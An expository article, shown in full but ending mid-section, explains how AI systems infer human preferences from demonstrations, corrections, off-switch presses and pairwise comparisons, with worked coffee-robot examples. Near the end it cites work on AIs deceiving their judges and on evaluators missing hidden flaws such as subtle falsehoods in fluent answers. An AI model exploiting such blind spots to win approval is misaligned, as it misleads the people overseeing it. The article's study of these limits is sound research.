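# What preference-inference methods assume about the human teacher and about oversight

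## How preferences are inferred from human behaviour

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from what they do or say. Economists study a version of it called revealed preference. Engineers took it up because they found it hard to specify for a machine everything that makes one way of doing a task better than another. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a person's demonstrations of a task. Preference learning starts from judgements about which of two results is better, and it became widely known through the training of large language models (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Learning from corrections starts from cases where someone steps in and changes what a machine is doing. In each case, the person who supplies the evidence is called the teacher, whether or not they mean to teach.

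An action can have several explanations, so an observer can infer a preference from it only by assuming something about how the person's wants lead to actions. This assumption is called the human model. For each thing the person might want, it gives the probability of each thing they might do. Suppose someone carrying coffee walks round a rug instead of across it. They may want to keep the rug clean. They may also have gone round out of habit, failed to notice that the way across was clear, or known that a robot was watching and wanted to set it a careful example. Watching the steps more closely will not settle which explanation is right.

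Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the need for a model of how preferences produce behaviour, which they call a "behavioural model". They point out that a complete model of this kind for humans would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Nobody has one, so every working method uses a far simpler model and is wrong about people to some degree. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that a very mild mismatch between model and person can produce a very large error in the inferred preferences. Learning the model from behaviour along with the preferences does not easily solve this problem, for reasons given in *What observed behaviour alone can show*.

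### Rewards, policies and trajectories

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At any moment the world is in some state, which includes facts such as where the robot stands and whether the rug is dirty. When the robot takes an action, the world moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, from start to finish. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of taking each action, in every state, including states that have never come up.

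A reward function uses numbers to represent what is better or worse. In the textbook version, which Kaufmann and colleagues set out, it scores each action in each state, and the scores along a trajectory add up to a total, usually with later rewards counting for less. Only the total matters here, so "the reward of a trajectory" means that total. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward function and the machine looks for a good policy. Preference inference instead starts with known behaviour and infers the reward function from it.

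In a simple example, a robot has to fetch coffee, and a rug lies between it and the kitchen. The robot can cross the rug, go around it or stay put. The person it works for has one of two reward functions.

| | Cross the rug | Go round it | Stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the rug matters | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| If speed matters | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who cares about the rug would rather go without coffee than have wheel marks on the rug. Someone in a hurry wants the coffee immediately but prefers late coffee to none. The robot starts by assigning a probability of 0.50 to each hypothesis about which kind of person it serves.

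### From a choice to a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard recipe for revising such a belief. For each hypothesis, multiply how probable it was beforehand (the prior) by how probable it made the thing that then happened (the likelihood). Rescale the products so that they add up to one, and the results are the new probabilities (the posterior). With r for a reward function and c for what the person did:

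P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the bar means "given". The likelihood P(c | r) is the human model. An action is therefore evidence for a reward function only to the extent that the model makes the action more probable under that function than under the alternatives. If someone who cares about the rug and someone in a hurry were equally likely to go round, the robot would learn nothing from seeing a person go round.

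People seem to reason about one another in a similar way. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants predicted the choices of artificial agents whose preferences the researchers had fixed in advance. A Bayesian model with a continuous range of possible preferences matched the participants' predictions better than non-Bayesian models or models that sort people into a few types.

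*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gave the human model a general form that later work has adopted. It treats every piece of feedback, whether a demonstration, a physical push or a press of the off switch, as a choice that is roughly rational for the reward the person has in mind. To model a piece of feedback this way, a designer has to specify a choice set and a grounding. The choice set, C, contains the options the person chose from, which *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes as what the human could have done. The grounding, ψ, maps each option to a trajectory or to a probability distribution over trajectories. It is necessary because rewards are defined on trajectories, so a button press or the sentence "avoid the rug" has a reward only through the robot behaviour it stands for.

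With both in place, the probability that the person picks option c is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set, and exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. In short, P(choice | r) is proportional to exp(β · r(choice)). This is Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options exponentially more often, and their mistakes are random noise. The rationality parameter β sets how much noise there is.

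A person now demonstrates how to fetch the coffee and goes round the rug. The choice set contains all three courses of action, and β = 1. If the rug matters, the weights are exp(0) = 1 for crossing it, exp(2) = 7.39 for going round and exp(1) = 2.72 for staying. These add up to 11.11, so the probability of going round is 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. If speed matters, the same three weights belong to different options, and the probability of going round is 2.72 / 11.11, or 0.24. Multiplying each probability by the prior of 0.50 gives 0.33 and 0.12. Rescaling these to add up to one gives 0.73 and 0.27, so the demonstration has raised the probability that the rug matters from 0.50 to 0.73.

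The robot remains far from certain because, on this model, a person in a hurry still goes round about a quarter of the time. A second identical demonstration would raise the robot's confidence to 0.88, but only if the two demonstrations are independent given the reward function. Jeon and colleagues state this assumption when they combine several pieces of feedback. It fails if the person goes round twice out of habit, in which case the two demonstrations provide less than twice the evidence of one.

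### What the person chose from

Some choice sets are explicit, as when a person is shown two video clips to compare. Others are implicit, and the designer has to assume what the alternatives were. The table gives the choice sets and groundings that Jeon and colleagues propose for five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Choice set | Trajectory each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
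| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have demonstrated | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot at that moment | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | For "off", what the robot did up to then, followed by standing still; for "nothing", the whole planned trajectory |
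| Initial state of the world | Every state the robot might have found on arrival | Any past human trajectory that ends in that state, all equally likely |

The entry for switching off comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which models a person who can let a robot act or shut it down. Jeon and colleagues extended the model from a single decision to a whole trajectory. Pressing the button is then evidence that standing still from that point on is better than what the robot was about to do.

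Language fits the same pattern, and it shows how much a robot can infer from the options a person did not choose. A robot that never moves has obeyed the instruction "do not go into the water". But someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so, and the robot can infer this by considering the other instructions the person could have given. Jeon and colleagues also point out that a person's choice of one type of feedback over another is evidence, which few designers had used. Someone who reaches for the off switch, for example, could have corrected the robot instead.

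The initial state of the world is the least obvious source of information about preferences, since nobody gives any feedback. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that enters a room where Alice has been living, with a fragile vase in the middle of the floor. Alice tells the robot to go to a door but forgets to mention the vase. Because most careless ways of moving about the room would have broken the vase, the robot can infer from its being intact that Alice has been avoiding it. This worked in small simulated rooms, but under strong assumptions. The robot had an accurate model of how actions change the world and, in the main tests, was given Alice's starting point. The method failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken. An intact vase there wasn't evidence that she cared about it, so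 the robot gave it almost no weight and broke it on the way to its own goal.

Designers can also disagree about the choice set for the same act. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) models an emergency stop as a choice among all the moments at which the person could have stopped the robot. A press at the tenth second is then also evidence against stopping at the ninth or eleventh, whereas with Jeon and colleagues' two options it is evidence only against carrying on. The two groups also differ on demonstrations. Where chance affects what happens next, a person cannot pick a whole trajectory in advance, so Ghosal and colleagues model a demonstration as a series of choices of single actions. An implicit choice set is always a guess, and *Modelling a teacher who makes mistakes* covers what follows from a wrong one.

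The framework remains in use. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six kinds of feedback in terms of choice sets and groundings, including numerical ratings and descriptions of which situations are good. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the framework to compare demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops on equal terms.

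### How reliably the person chooses

At β = 0, the teacher picks at random, so their behaviour gives no evidence about their preferences. In the limit of infinite β, the teacher always picks the best option, so each choice rules out every reward function under which another option would have been better. In the coffee example, one demonstration of going round leaves the probability that the rug matters at 0.50 when β is 0, and raises it to 0.73 when β is 1, 0.88 when β is 2 and above 0.99 when β is 5. Two demonstrations at β = 1 also gave 0.88, so in this example assuming the teacher is twice as reliable has the same effect as watching them twice. A value of β can be interpreted only alongside the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

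*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the Boltzmann formula to the choice axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, under which the probability of choosing an option is its desirability divided by the summed desirability of all the options. Making desirability an exponential function of reward yields the formula. Jeon and colleagues offer a separate justification. Many patterns of choice are consistent with a person falling short of the best option by a fixed average amount. Of these, the Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy, meaning that it assumes nothing else about the person. A larger average shortfall corresponds to a lower β.

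Skalse and Abate count Boltzmann rationality, optimality and maximum causal entropy as the three standard human models in IRL. Optimality assumes that the teacher never errs. Maximum causal entropy describes a person who gives up some reward to keep their behaviour as random as possible. This captures a sensible kind of caution. For example, a traveller may choose a slow direct train over a route with several changes that is faster only if nothing goes wrong.

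The Boltzmann formula inherits a known weakness of Luce's rule, which is that adding a near-copy of one option takes probability away from all the others. Bobu and colleagues tested this with 80 online participants, who chose routes round an obstacle on a grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5% of the people who picked a good route went left. Other participants saw the same grid with two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann model predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, but it was 41%. The researchers' own model, which gives less weight to options that resemble others, predicted 47.5%, and the difference from the observed share was not statistically significant. This was a small study of a simple task, but the distortion carries over to inference. If the coffee robot's designer lists going round the left side of the rug and going round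 the right side as separate, equally good options, the probability that the rug matters rises to only 0.67 after the same demonstration.

Someone also has to choose a value for β. Ghosal and colleagues noted that earlier work had mostly left it out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or had used one value for every kind of feedback. In simulations, they found that setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low, and they proved a result that partly explains why. If the teacher never errs, the true reward function remains among the best explanations of the data whatever β the robot assumes, but if the teacher errs, the likelihood of the true function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Suppose the person who went round the rug was in a hurry and took a wrong turn. A robot that assumes β = 1 still gives "speed matters" a probability of 0.27 and can correct its mistake later,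 while one that assumes β = 5 gives it less than 0.01. Ghosal and colleagues advise choosing a low value if β has to be guessed, but they recommend measuring it instead, by telling the teacher which reward to pursue, observing how well they pursue it, and fitting β to the result. In their simulations, a fitted value did about as well as the true one.

The teacher's reliability also affects which kind of feedback is worth asking for. Larian and colleagues compared the four kinds, assuming a teacher who makes no mistakes. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward function most, since one demonstration ranks a trajectory above every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it down most. In the coffee example, a flawless teacher who cares about the rug would go round it every time, so demonstrations would never show whether staying put is better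 than crossing, but the teacher could be asked to compare those two options directly. Ghosal and colleagues found that when teachers choose badly (low β), comparisons are more informative than demonstrations even for a single query.

Even a well-fitted β treats every judgement by the same person as equally trustworthy if it is constant. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, report that using a single β remains the usual practice in training language models. They instead used a language model to estimate how likely each human choice was to reflect a known cognitive bias, such as relying too heavily on the first figure one hears, and lowered β for the choices that were more likely to be biased. They trained models on data in which three out of four labels favoured the biased answer. With a varying β, the trained model gave the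 sound answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. With each constant β they tried, it did so less than 2% of the time. No positive constant could have fixed this, because multiplying every reward by the same number does not change which answer most of the labels favour. However, the researchers constructed the biased labels themselves, and the gains almost disappeared for the few biases that the judging model could not recognise. The method also relies on that model to determine which of a person's choices are mistakes, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism.

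### Five questions for any method

A designer who fills in the Boltzmann formula makes assumptions, often without noticing, about five things: how competent the teacher is, what they chose from, what they could see, whether they knew they were teaching, and whether they were present when the system acted. Kaufmann and colleagues sort feedback by related criteria: whether the person watches the behaviour, produces it or shares control of it, whether the feedback is explicit or a by-product of something else, and whether the person means to teach.

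The coffee calculation assumed an answer to each question. Its β of 1 described a person who picks their best option about two times in three. Its choice set included crossing the rug. If a chair had blocked that route, going round would have left the robot's belief at 0.50, because both kinds of person prefer going round to staying put by the same margin. The calculation also assumed that the person had noticed the rug. Ghosal and colleagues' model of the emergency stop makes a much stronger assumption about what the person sees. In that model, the person sees the robot's whole planned trajectory before choosing when to halt it, whereas someone standing in a kitchen sees only what the robot has done so far.

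People can behave differently when they know they are teaching. Someone fetching their own coffee takes whatever route suits them, but when showing a robot what to do, they may take a wide detour around the rug to make clear that it should be avoided. A robot that treats the detour as an ordinary choice of route will conclude that the person wants to avoid the floor near the rug as well.

Whether the owner is present matters most when they do nothing. If the owner watches the robot cross the rug and could switch it off but chooses not to, that choice is evidence that they do not mind. If the owner is asleep when the robot crosses the rug, their inaction is no evidence, because they did not choose it.

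## Demonstrations and the expert they assume

Designers of IRL methods have usually answered these five questions with one assumption, that the teacher is an expert. Ng and Russell, who posed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assumed that the expert behaves optimally. Later researchers weakened this assumption, first to an expert who outperforms the alternatives by a margin, and then to one who usually does well but makes random errors.

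### From a perfect expert to a noisy one

In Ng and Russell's version, the observer knows the possible states and actions and how each action changes the world. The observer also sees the expert's behaviour, either as a complete policy or as a set of sampled trajectories, and has to find a reward function for which that behaviour is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, writes out the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. For every state s and every alternative action a,

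Σ P(s′ | s, expert's action) · V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the total reward the expert collects from state s′ onward, and both sums run over the possible next states. So the expert's action must lead, on average, to states at least as good as those any other action leads to.

Too many reward functions pass this test, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and dealt with it by choosing the reward function that best separates the observed policy from other policies. They also added a penalty that favours simple reward functions, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. The behaviour itself doesn't support either tie-breaker. For example, someone who always goes round the rug may only slightly prefer that route.

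Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) showed that a robot can match an expert's performance without recovering the expert's reward function. They assumed the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a car has just hit another one or is in the middle lane. A policy's total reward is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, which are the average amounts of each feature it accumulates. A robot whose feature expectations match the expert's therefore gets as much reward as the expert, whatever the weights are.

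Their algorithm starts a list of policies with a random one. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. When the widest margin falls below a small threshold, some mixture of the listed policies performs within that threshold of the expert. The expert only has to be "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise a reward of this form. But the algorithm only guarantees that the robot will do about as well as the expert, so a robot that learns from a poor driver will also drive poorly.

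Imperfect experts also cause trouble for methods based on margins. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that when a demonstrator makes mistakes, there may be no reward function that makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than everything else. Matching the features of an imperfect expert can also require a mixture of policies, and many different mixtures will do. Ziebart and colleagues considered all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's average feature counts, and chose the one with the greatest entropy, which is again a Boltzmann distribution, here over whole trajectories:

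P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Here ζ is a trajectory, f(ζ) lists how much of each feature it contains, and θ lists the weights, so θ · f(ζ) is the trajectory's reward. Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f(ζ)) over every possible trajectory. To find the weights that make the demonstrations most probable, a designer starts with any weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction of the gradient:

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ | θ) · f(ζ)

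The term f̃ is the average feature count in the demonstrations, and the sum is the average the model predicts with its current weights. A feature's weight goes up if the expert shows more of that feature than the model predicts, and down if the expert shows less. Fitting ends when the two averages match.

Suppose a person steers the coffee robot on ten errands, going round the rug seven times, crossing it once and staying put twice. The wheel-marks feature is 1 for crossing and averages 0.1 over the demonstrations. The coffee feature is 1 for crossing or going round and averages 0.8. With both weights at zero, the model gives each option a probability of one third, so it predicts averages of 0.33 and 0.67. The gradient is therefore −0.23 for wheel marks and +0.13 for coffee. Fitting ends with weights of −1.95 for wheel marks and 1.25 for coffee, which reproduce the observed frequencies exactly.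 A robot that copied the person would mark the rug one time in ten, whereas one that maximised the inferred reward would go round every time, which improves on the person if the other three errands were mistakes.

The expert's apparent mistakes may not have been mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with the branch of economics that infers preferences from sequences of decisions. Economists in that field assume that people always choose the best option but respond to things the analyst cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that under standard assumptions about these hidden influences, the economists' model and the noisy-expert model give identical choice probabilities. No amount of this data can therefore show whether the person who crossed the rug slipped up or knew that it was about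 to go to the cleaners. A robot that always goes round the rug would avoid the person's slips, but it would also ignore any good reasons they had for crossing.

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, applies the noise to single actions instead of whole trajectories. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the total reward for taking action a in state s and behaving perfectly afterwards. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which begin the same way. Their model gives each path a probability of one third. The action-based model gives the separate path one half and the other two a quarter each, because the first choice is between two directions. Those probabilities change for the trip from B to A.

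Ziebart and colleagues tested the models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the models predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403 from their start and end points. The maximum-entropy model got at least 90% of the route right on 53.0% of trips, compared with 50.4% for the action model, 46.6% for a maximum-margin method and 43.1% for predicting the fastest route. Rawat and Rust describe a later, far larger system that was trained on 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16–24%.

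The 2008 formula assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour, so it is only approximate when outcomes depend partly on chance. Many current methods instead use maximum causal entropy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for rewards built from weighted features, the excess error of such a method shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees shrank only as 1/√n, so halving the error bound took four times as many demonstrations rather than twice as many. The new result holds even if no reward function under consideration explains the teacher's behaviour, but more data then brings the method closer to the best-fitting reward function, which may not be the teacher's own.

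### What the word "expert" includes

Even models that allow for noise in the expert's choices describe an idealised person. The standard models combine five assumptions about the teacher, and if any of them is false, the resulting behaviour can look like a preference.

| Assumption | Where it enters the model | What can go wrong if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The person can do the task | Better trajectories are more probable | A clumsy result looks like the intended one |
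| The person knows how the world responds | The model scores actions by their real consequences | Someone who wrongly thinks the rug is slippery seems to care about keeping it clean |
| The person considers every possible trajectory | Z(θ) adds up all of them | A driver who has never heard of a shortcut seems to dislike it |
| The person does not change while being watched | A single policy produces all the data | Early fumbling and later skill blend into one steady preference |
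| The person acts as if no learner were there | Only the reward of a trajectory affects its probability | Someone who moves slowly so that the robot can follow seems to like moving slowly |

In the taxi study, the researchers had to make several choices before they could treat the data as coming from an expert. They modeled 25 drivers over twelve weeks as one person with one set of weights, and discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too full of loops. They compared each route only with a smaller set of reasonably good routes, mainly to speed up the computation, so their model did not assume that drivers had considered every way across the city.

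A close fit to the data does not confirm the assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action some probability is noisily optimal for some reward function. If drivers do not use a road because they do not know about it, the method can still find a reward function that fits their behavior perfectly.

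### What remains unknown about an ideal expert

Suppose that all five assumptions hold, that the robot knows exactly how noisy the teacher is, and that it has unlimited demonstrations. It still cannot identify the reward function. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over possible next states. The discount factor γ is the weight on a reward that comes one step later. This change to the reward is called potential shaping, and it leaves the teacher's behaviour unchanged.

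An example with γ = 0.5 shows why. The coffee robot starts at the door. Crossing the rug takes two steps, one onto the rug and one off it into the kitchen, where the errand ends. Going round takes one long step. The teacher objects to the robot driving onto the rug (−2) and slightly dislikes the effort of going round (−1). We set Φ to −4 on the rug and to 0 at the door and in the kitchen.

| State and action | True reward | Shaping adds | Rival reward |
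|---|---|---|---|
| At the door, drive onto the rug | −2 | 0 − 0.5 × (−4) = +2 | 0 |
| At the door, go round | −1 | 0 − 0.5 × 0 = 0 | −1 |
| On the rug, carry on to the kitchen | 0 | −4 − 0.5 × 0 = −4 | −4 |

A person with the rival reward would be strange, because they would not mind the robot driving onto the rug but would hate it driving off. Crossing still totals −2 + 0.5 × 0 = −2 under the true reward and 0 + 0.5 × (−4) = −2 under the rival. Going round is worth −1 under both. With β = 1, the teacher goes round with probability 0.73 under either reward, so the two cannot be distinguished by any number of demonstrations.

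The same holds for any Φ. Along a trajectory through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, shaping adds

[Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁)] + γ[Φ(s₁) − γΦ(s₂)] + γ²[Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₃)] + …

The −γΦ(s₁) term cancels the +γΦ(s₁) term, and the same happens for every later state, so only Φ(s₀) remains. If the trajectory ends, Φ must be zero in the final state, as it is in the kitchen. Every option the person has from s₀ gains the same amount, so the differences between the options stay the same. Where chance affects the next state, the terms cancel on average.

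Kang gives the full proof for noisy experts and a converse, which he credits to the economists Magnac and Thesmar and to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021): if two reward functions produce the same noisy behaviour in the same environment, they differ only by potential shaping. Noise helps the observer here. A perfect expert would go round every time, which would show only that going round is better. The noisy expert goes round with frequency 0.73, from which the observer can also infer that going round is better by exactly 1.

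This ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that every reward function in the shaped family gives the same difference in value between any two policies, so a robot can use any of them to decide which policy is better. It can even use the logarithm of the teacher's action probabilities as the reward. In the example, the rewards would be −0.31 for going round, −1.31 for driving onto the rug and 0 for carrying on. This reward function only records how often the person took each action, but it ranks policies correctly in the environment where the person took them.

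The ambiguity matters once the environment changes. Suppose a faster robot can cross the rug in one step, so that it never begins a step on the rug. Under the true reward, crossing is still worth −2 and going round −1, so the robot should go round. Under the rival reward, crossing is now worth 0, because the penalty of 4 applied only to a step that began on the rug. A robot that had learned the rival reward would drive across the rug, even though this reward fit every demonstration perfectly.

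Researchers often infer preferences in order to predict behaviour in new conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had been very high for so long that past data could not show what a cut would do. Economists estimated what car buyers wanted and simulated other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher fuel tax, would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. A forecast like this depends on which reward function the analyst picks from those that fit the data.

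Economists usually pick one by fixing an anchor, which means declaring the reward of one action in each state. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is the payoff from replacing the engine. In the coffee example, declaring that carrying on from the rug has reward 0 rules out the rival reward. But declaring it to be −4 would rule out the true reward instead and fit the demonstrations equally well, so the anchor has to come from knowledge outside the demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends the method to other kinds of outside knowledge. In medicine, for example, records of how patients fared under standard care could fix the average reward in each state.

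Adversarial IRL, a method from 2017, tries to learn the split between reward and potential from the data. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the robot's, using a score with one part for the reward and another for the potential. Kang shows that this resolves the ambiguity and recovers the reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the expert's data covers a sufficiently connected set of states, and training reaches an exact equilibrium.

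Cao and colleagues proved that demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can also resolve the ambiguity. In the example, an observer who also watched the teacher steer the faster robot would see it go round with probability 0.73 under the true reward and 0.27 under the rival.

### When many answers are correct

Fine-tuning a language model on example answers is also a form of learning from demonstrations. The usual method adjusts the model to make the example answers as probable as possible, which amounts to copying the people who wrote them. But a mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ only in method or wording, and the user needs just one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that copying works well if the writers' habits belong to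 a small, known family of policies. This is a strong assumption, since it requires a model of how particular people choose among correct answers. The paper also proves that copying can fail if we assume only that the standard of correctness belongs to a known family.

For example, suppose a question has 20 possible answers, of which 11 are correct under the true standard and 10 under a rival standard, with only one answer correct under both. The teacher always gives that shared answer. A learner that assumes the teacher picks at random among the correct answers gives each demonstration a probability of 1/11 under the true standard and 1/10 under the rival, so it favours the rival. It then spreads its own answers over the rival's ten, nine of which are wrong. More demonstrations make the learner more confident in the rival, even though the teacher never makes a mistake.

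In Joshi and colleagues' alternative, the learner gives every candidate standard a weight of 1 and chooses the answer whose accepting standards have the most total weight, without modeling the teacher's habits. After seeing the teacher's answer, it discards every standard that rejects that answer and doubles the weight of each remaining standard that rejects the learner's answer. The learner never finds out whether its own answer was right. The total weight still cannot grow, because the learner chose the answer with the most weight, so the doubling adds no more than the discarding removes. The weight of the true standard doubles with every mistake, so the number of mistakes cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of standards. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. In the example with 20 answers, it always gives the shared answer and makes no mistakes.

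These theorems show that copying can fail, but they do not measure how often it fails in real language models. They also show that a learner needs much less than the full "expert" assumption. The teacher may favour some correct answers over others for any reason, and may change habits from one question to the next. But the logarithmic limit on mistakes assumes that every answer the teacher gives is correct. Joshi and colleagues also cover teachers who make errors, but there the learner aims only to do nearly as well as the teacher.

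Competence is the hardest part of the assumption to give up. Most people cannot do a backflip, and their best demonstration might be a small hop. A robot that assumed they could have demonstrated any trajectory would conclude that they wanted a hop. If it knew their limits, it would learn only that they preferred the hop to the other things they could do, and would not learn how a backflip should look. Yet the same people can recognise a well-executed backflip, as The Gradient notes, so they can still teach the robot by judging its attempts.

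## Comparisons and the judge they assume

Christiano and colleagues built a training method on this ability to recognise good work in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. After about 900 answers, the robot could do a backflip. Developers later applied the method to language models, using pairs of written answers instead of clips, and it became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The teacher is now a judge who compares finished attempts. People who step in while a system is still acting give a different kind of evidence, which *Corrections and the supervisor they assume* covers.

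### From votes to a reward model

The usual human model for a comparison is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the Boltzmann formula with a choice set of two. If A and B are two trajectories, or two answers to the same question, the probability that the judge picks A is

P(A over B) = σ(β · (r(A) − r(B))), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

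The function σ turns any number into a probability. With β = 1, a reward gap of 0 gives A 50% of the votes, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. We can also calculate the gap from the votes. If A's share is p, the gap is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divided by β.

In RLHF, designers first collect votes on pairs of answers. They then train a reward model, usually a neural network that reads an answer and outputs a number. For each vote, the network scores both answers, and training adjusts it to increase the average of ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which makes the recorded votes as probable as possible. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its answers get high scores. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, does without the separate reward model. But as Xing (2026) notes in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, it assumes the same link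 between votes and rewards, so it makes the same assumptions about the judge.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from an earlier theorem about judges who see everything and fit the model perfectly. With unlimited votes from such a judge, the log-odds give the difference in reward between any two trajectories. As with demonstrations, the learner can infer the size of the difference only because the judge sometimes errs. The learner therefore knows every trajectory's reward up to an added constant, which does not affect which policy is best. The votes still do not show how the reward is spread along a trajectory, so they cannot rule out the rival reward function from the previous section, which gives each route the same total as the true one does.

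Suppose the judge watches the coffee robot cross the rug once and go round it once, and prefers going round. With β = 1, the probability of this answer is σ(2 − 0) = 0.88 if the rug matters and σ(1 − 2) = 0.27 if speed matters. Bayes' rule raises the probability that the rug matters from 0.50 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 0.77. A demonstration of going round raised it only to 0.73, because the demonstrator could also have stayed put, an option the comparison leaves out. Staying put is the second-best option for someone who cares about the rug, so that person would sometimes have chosen it. Someone in a hurry would rarely have done so, so removing the option changes their probability of going round less.

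### What a judge needs that a demonstrator does not

A judge does not need to be able to do the task. The designer also no longer has to guess the choice set, because the judge is shown both options.

Comparisons require someone to ask the judge, and the votes cover only the pairs the judge sees. Asking whether going round the rug is better than staying put would teach the coffee robot nothing, since people who care about the rug and people who don't would give the same answer. If the designer asks the judge to compare staying put with crossing the rug, and the judge prefers staying put, the probability that the rug matters rises to 0.86. The judge must also see and understand what makes one attempt better than the other. Someone who compares two clips filmed from the kitchen, where the robot arrives with the coffee, cannot take the rug into account. Someone who sees the wheel marks but mistakes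 them for part of the rug's pattern will not do so either.

In 2020, Jeon and colleagues tested which kind of feedback a robot should ask for. Before each request, their simulated robot calculated how much it could expect to learn about the reward function from a demonstration and from a comparison, then asked for whichever was more informative. In the environments they tried, demonstrations were better early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Two earlier groups had used this order but set it by hand. Larian and colleagues' results for flawless teachers fit the same pattern. The coffee example, with only three options, is too small to show the early advantage of demonstrations. It also uses the same β for both kinds of feedback, an assumption questioned in *Modelling a teacher who makes mistakes*.

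### When the judge overlooks the difference

Bradley–Terry treats a near-even vote as evidence that two options are almost equally good. Xing points out that the vote may also be near-even because one option is much worse in a way that few judges notice. For example, a fluent answer may contain a subtle falsehood, or a plan that looks helpful may cause trouble a year later. Xing calls comparisons between almost equal options "hard because close" and comparisons where few judges notice the flaw "hard because hidden".

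To separate the two, Xing replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with

log-odds = η + β · Δ

Δ is the reward gap that the judge would find after considering everything relevant. The default, η, covers whatever sways the vote regardless of merit, such as the order of the answers or a familiar format. The multiplier β has the same role as the rationality parameter, but it now represents attention and can differ between pairs. Xing bases the formula on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people look closely only as far as the effort is worth it. In that theory, β is one divided by the cost of information. The theory yields the formula only under certain conditions, so Xing assumes that the formula holds for votes in general.

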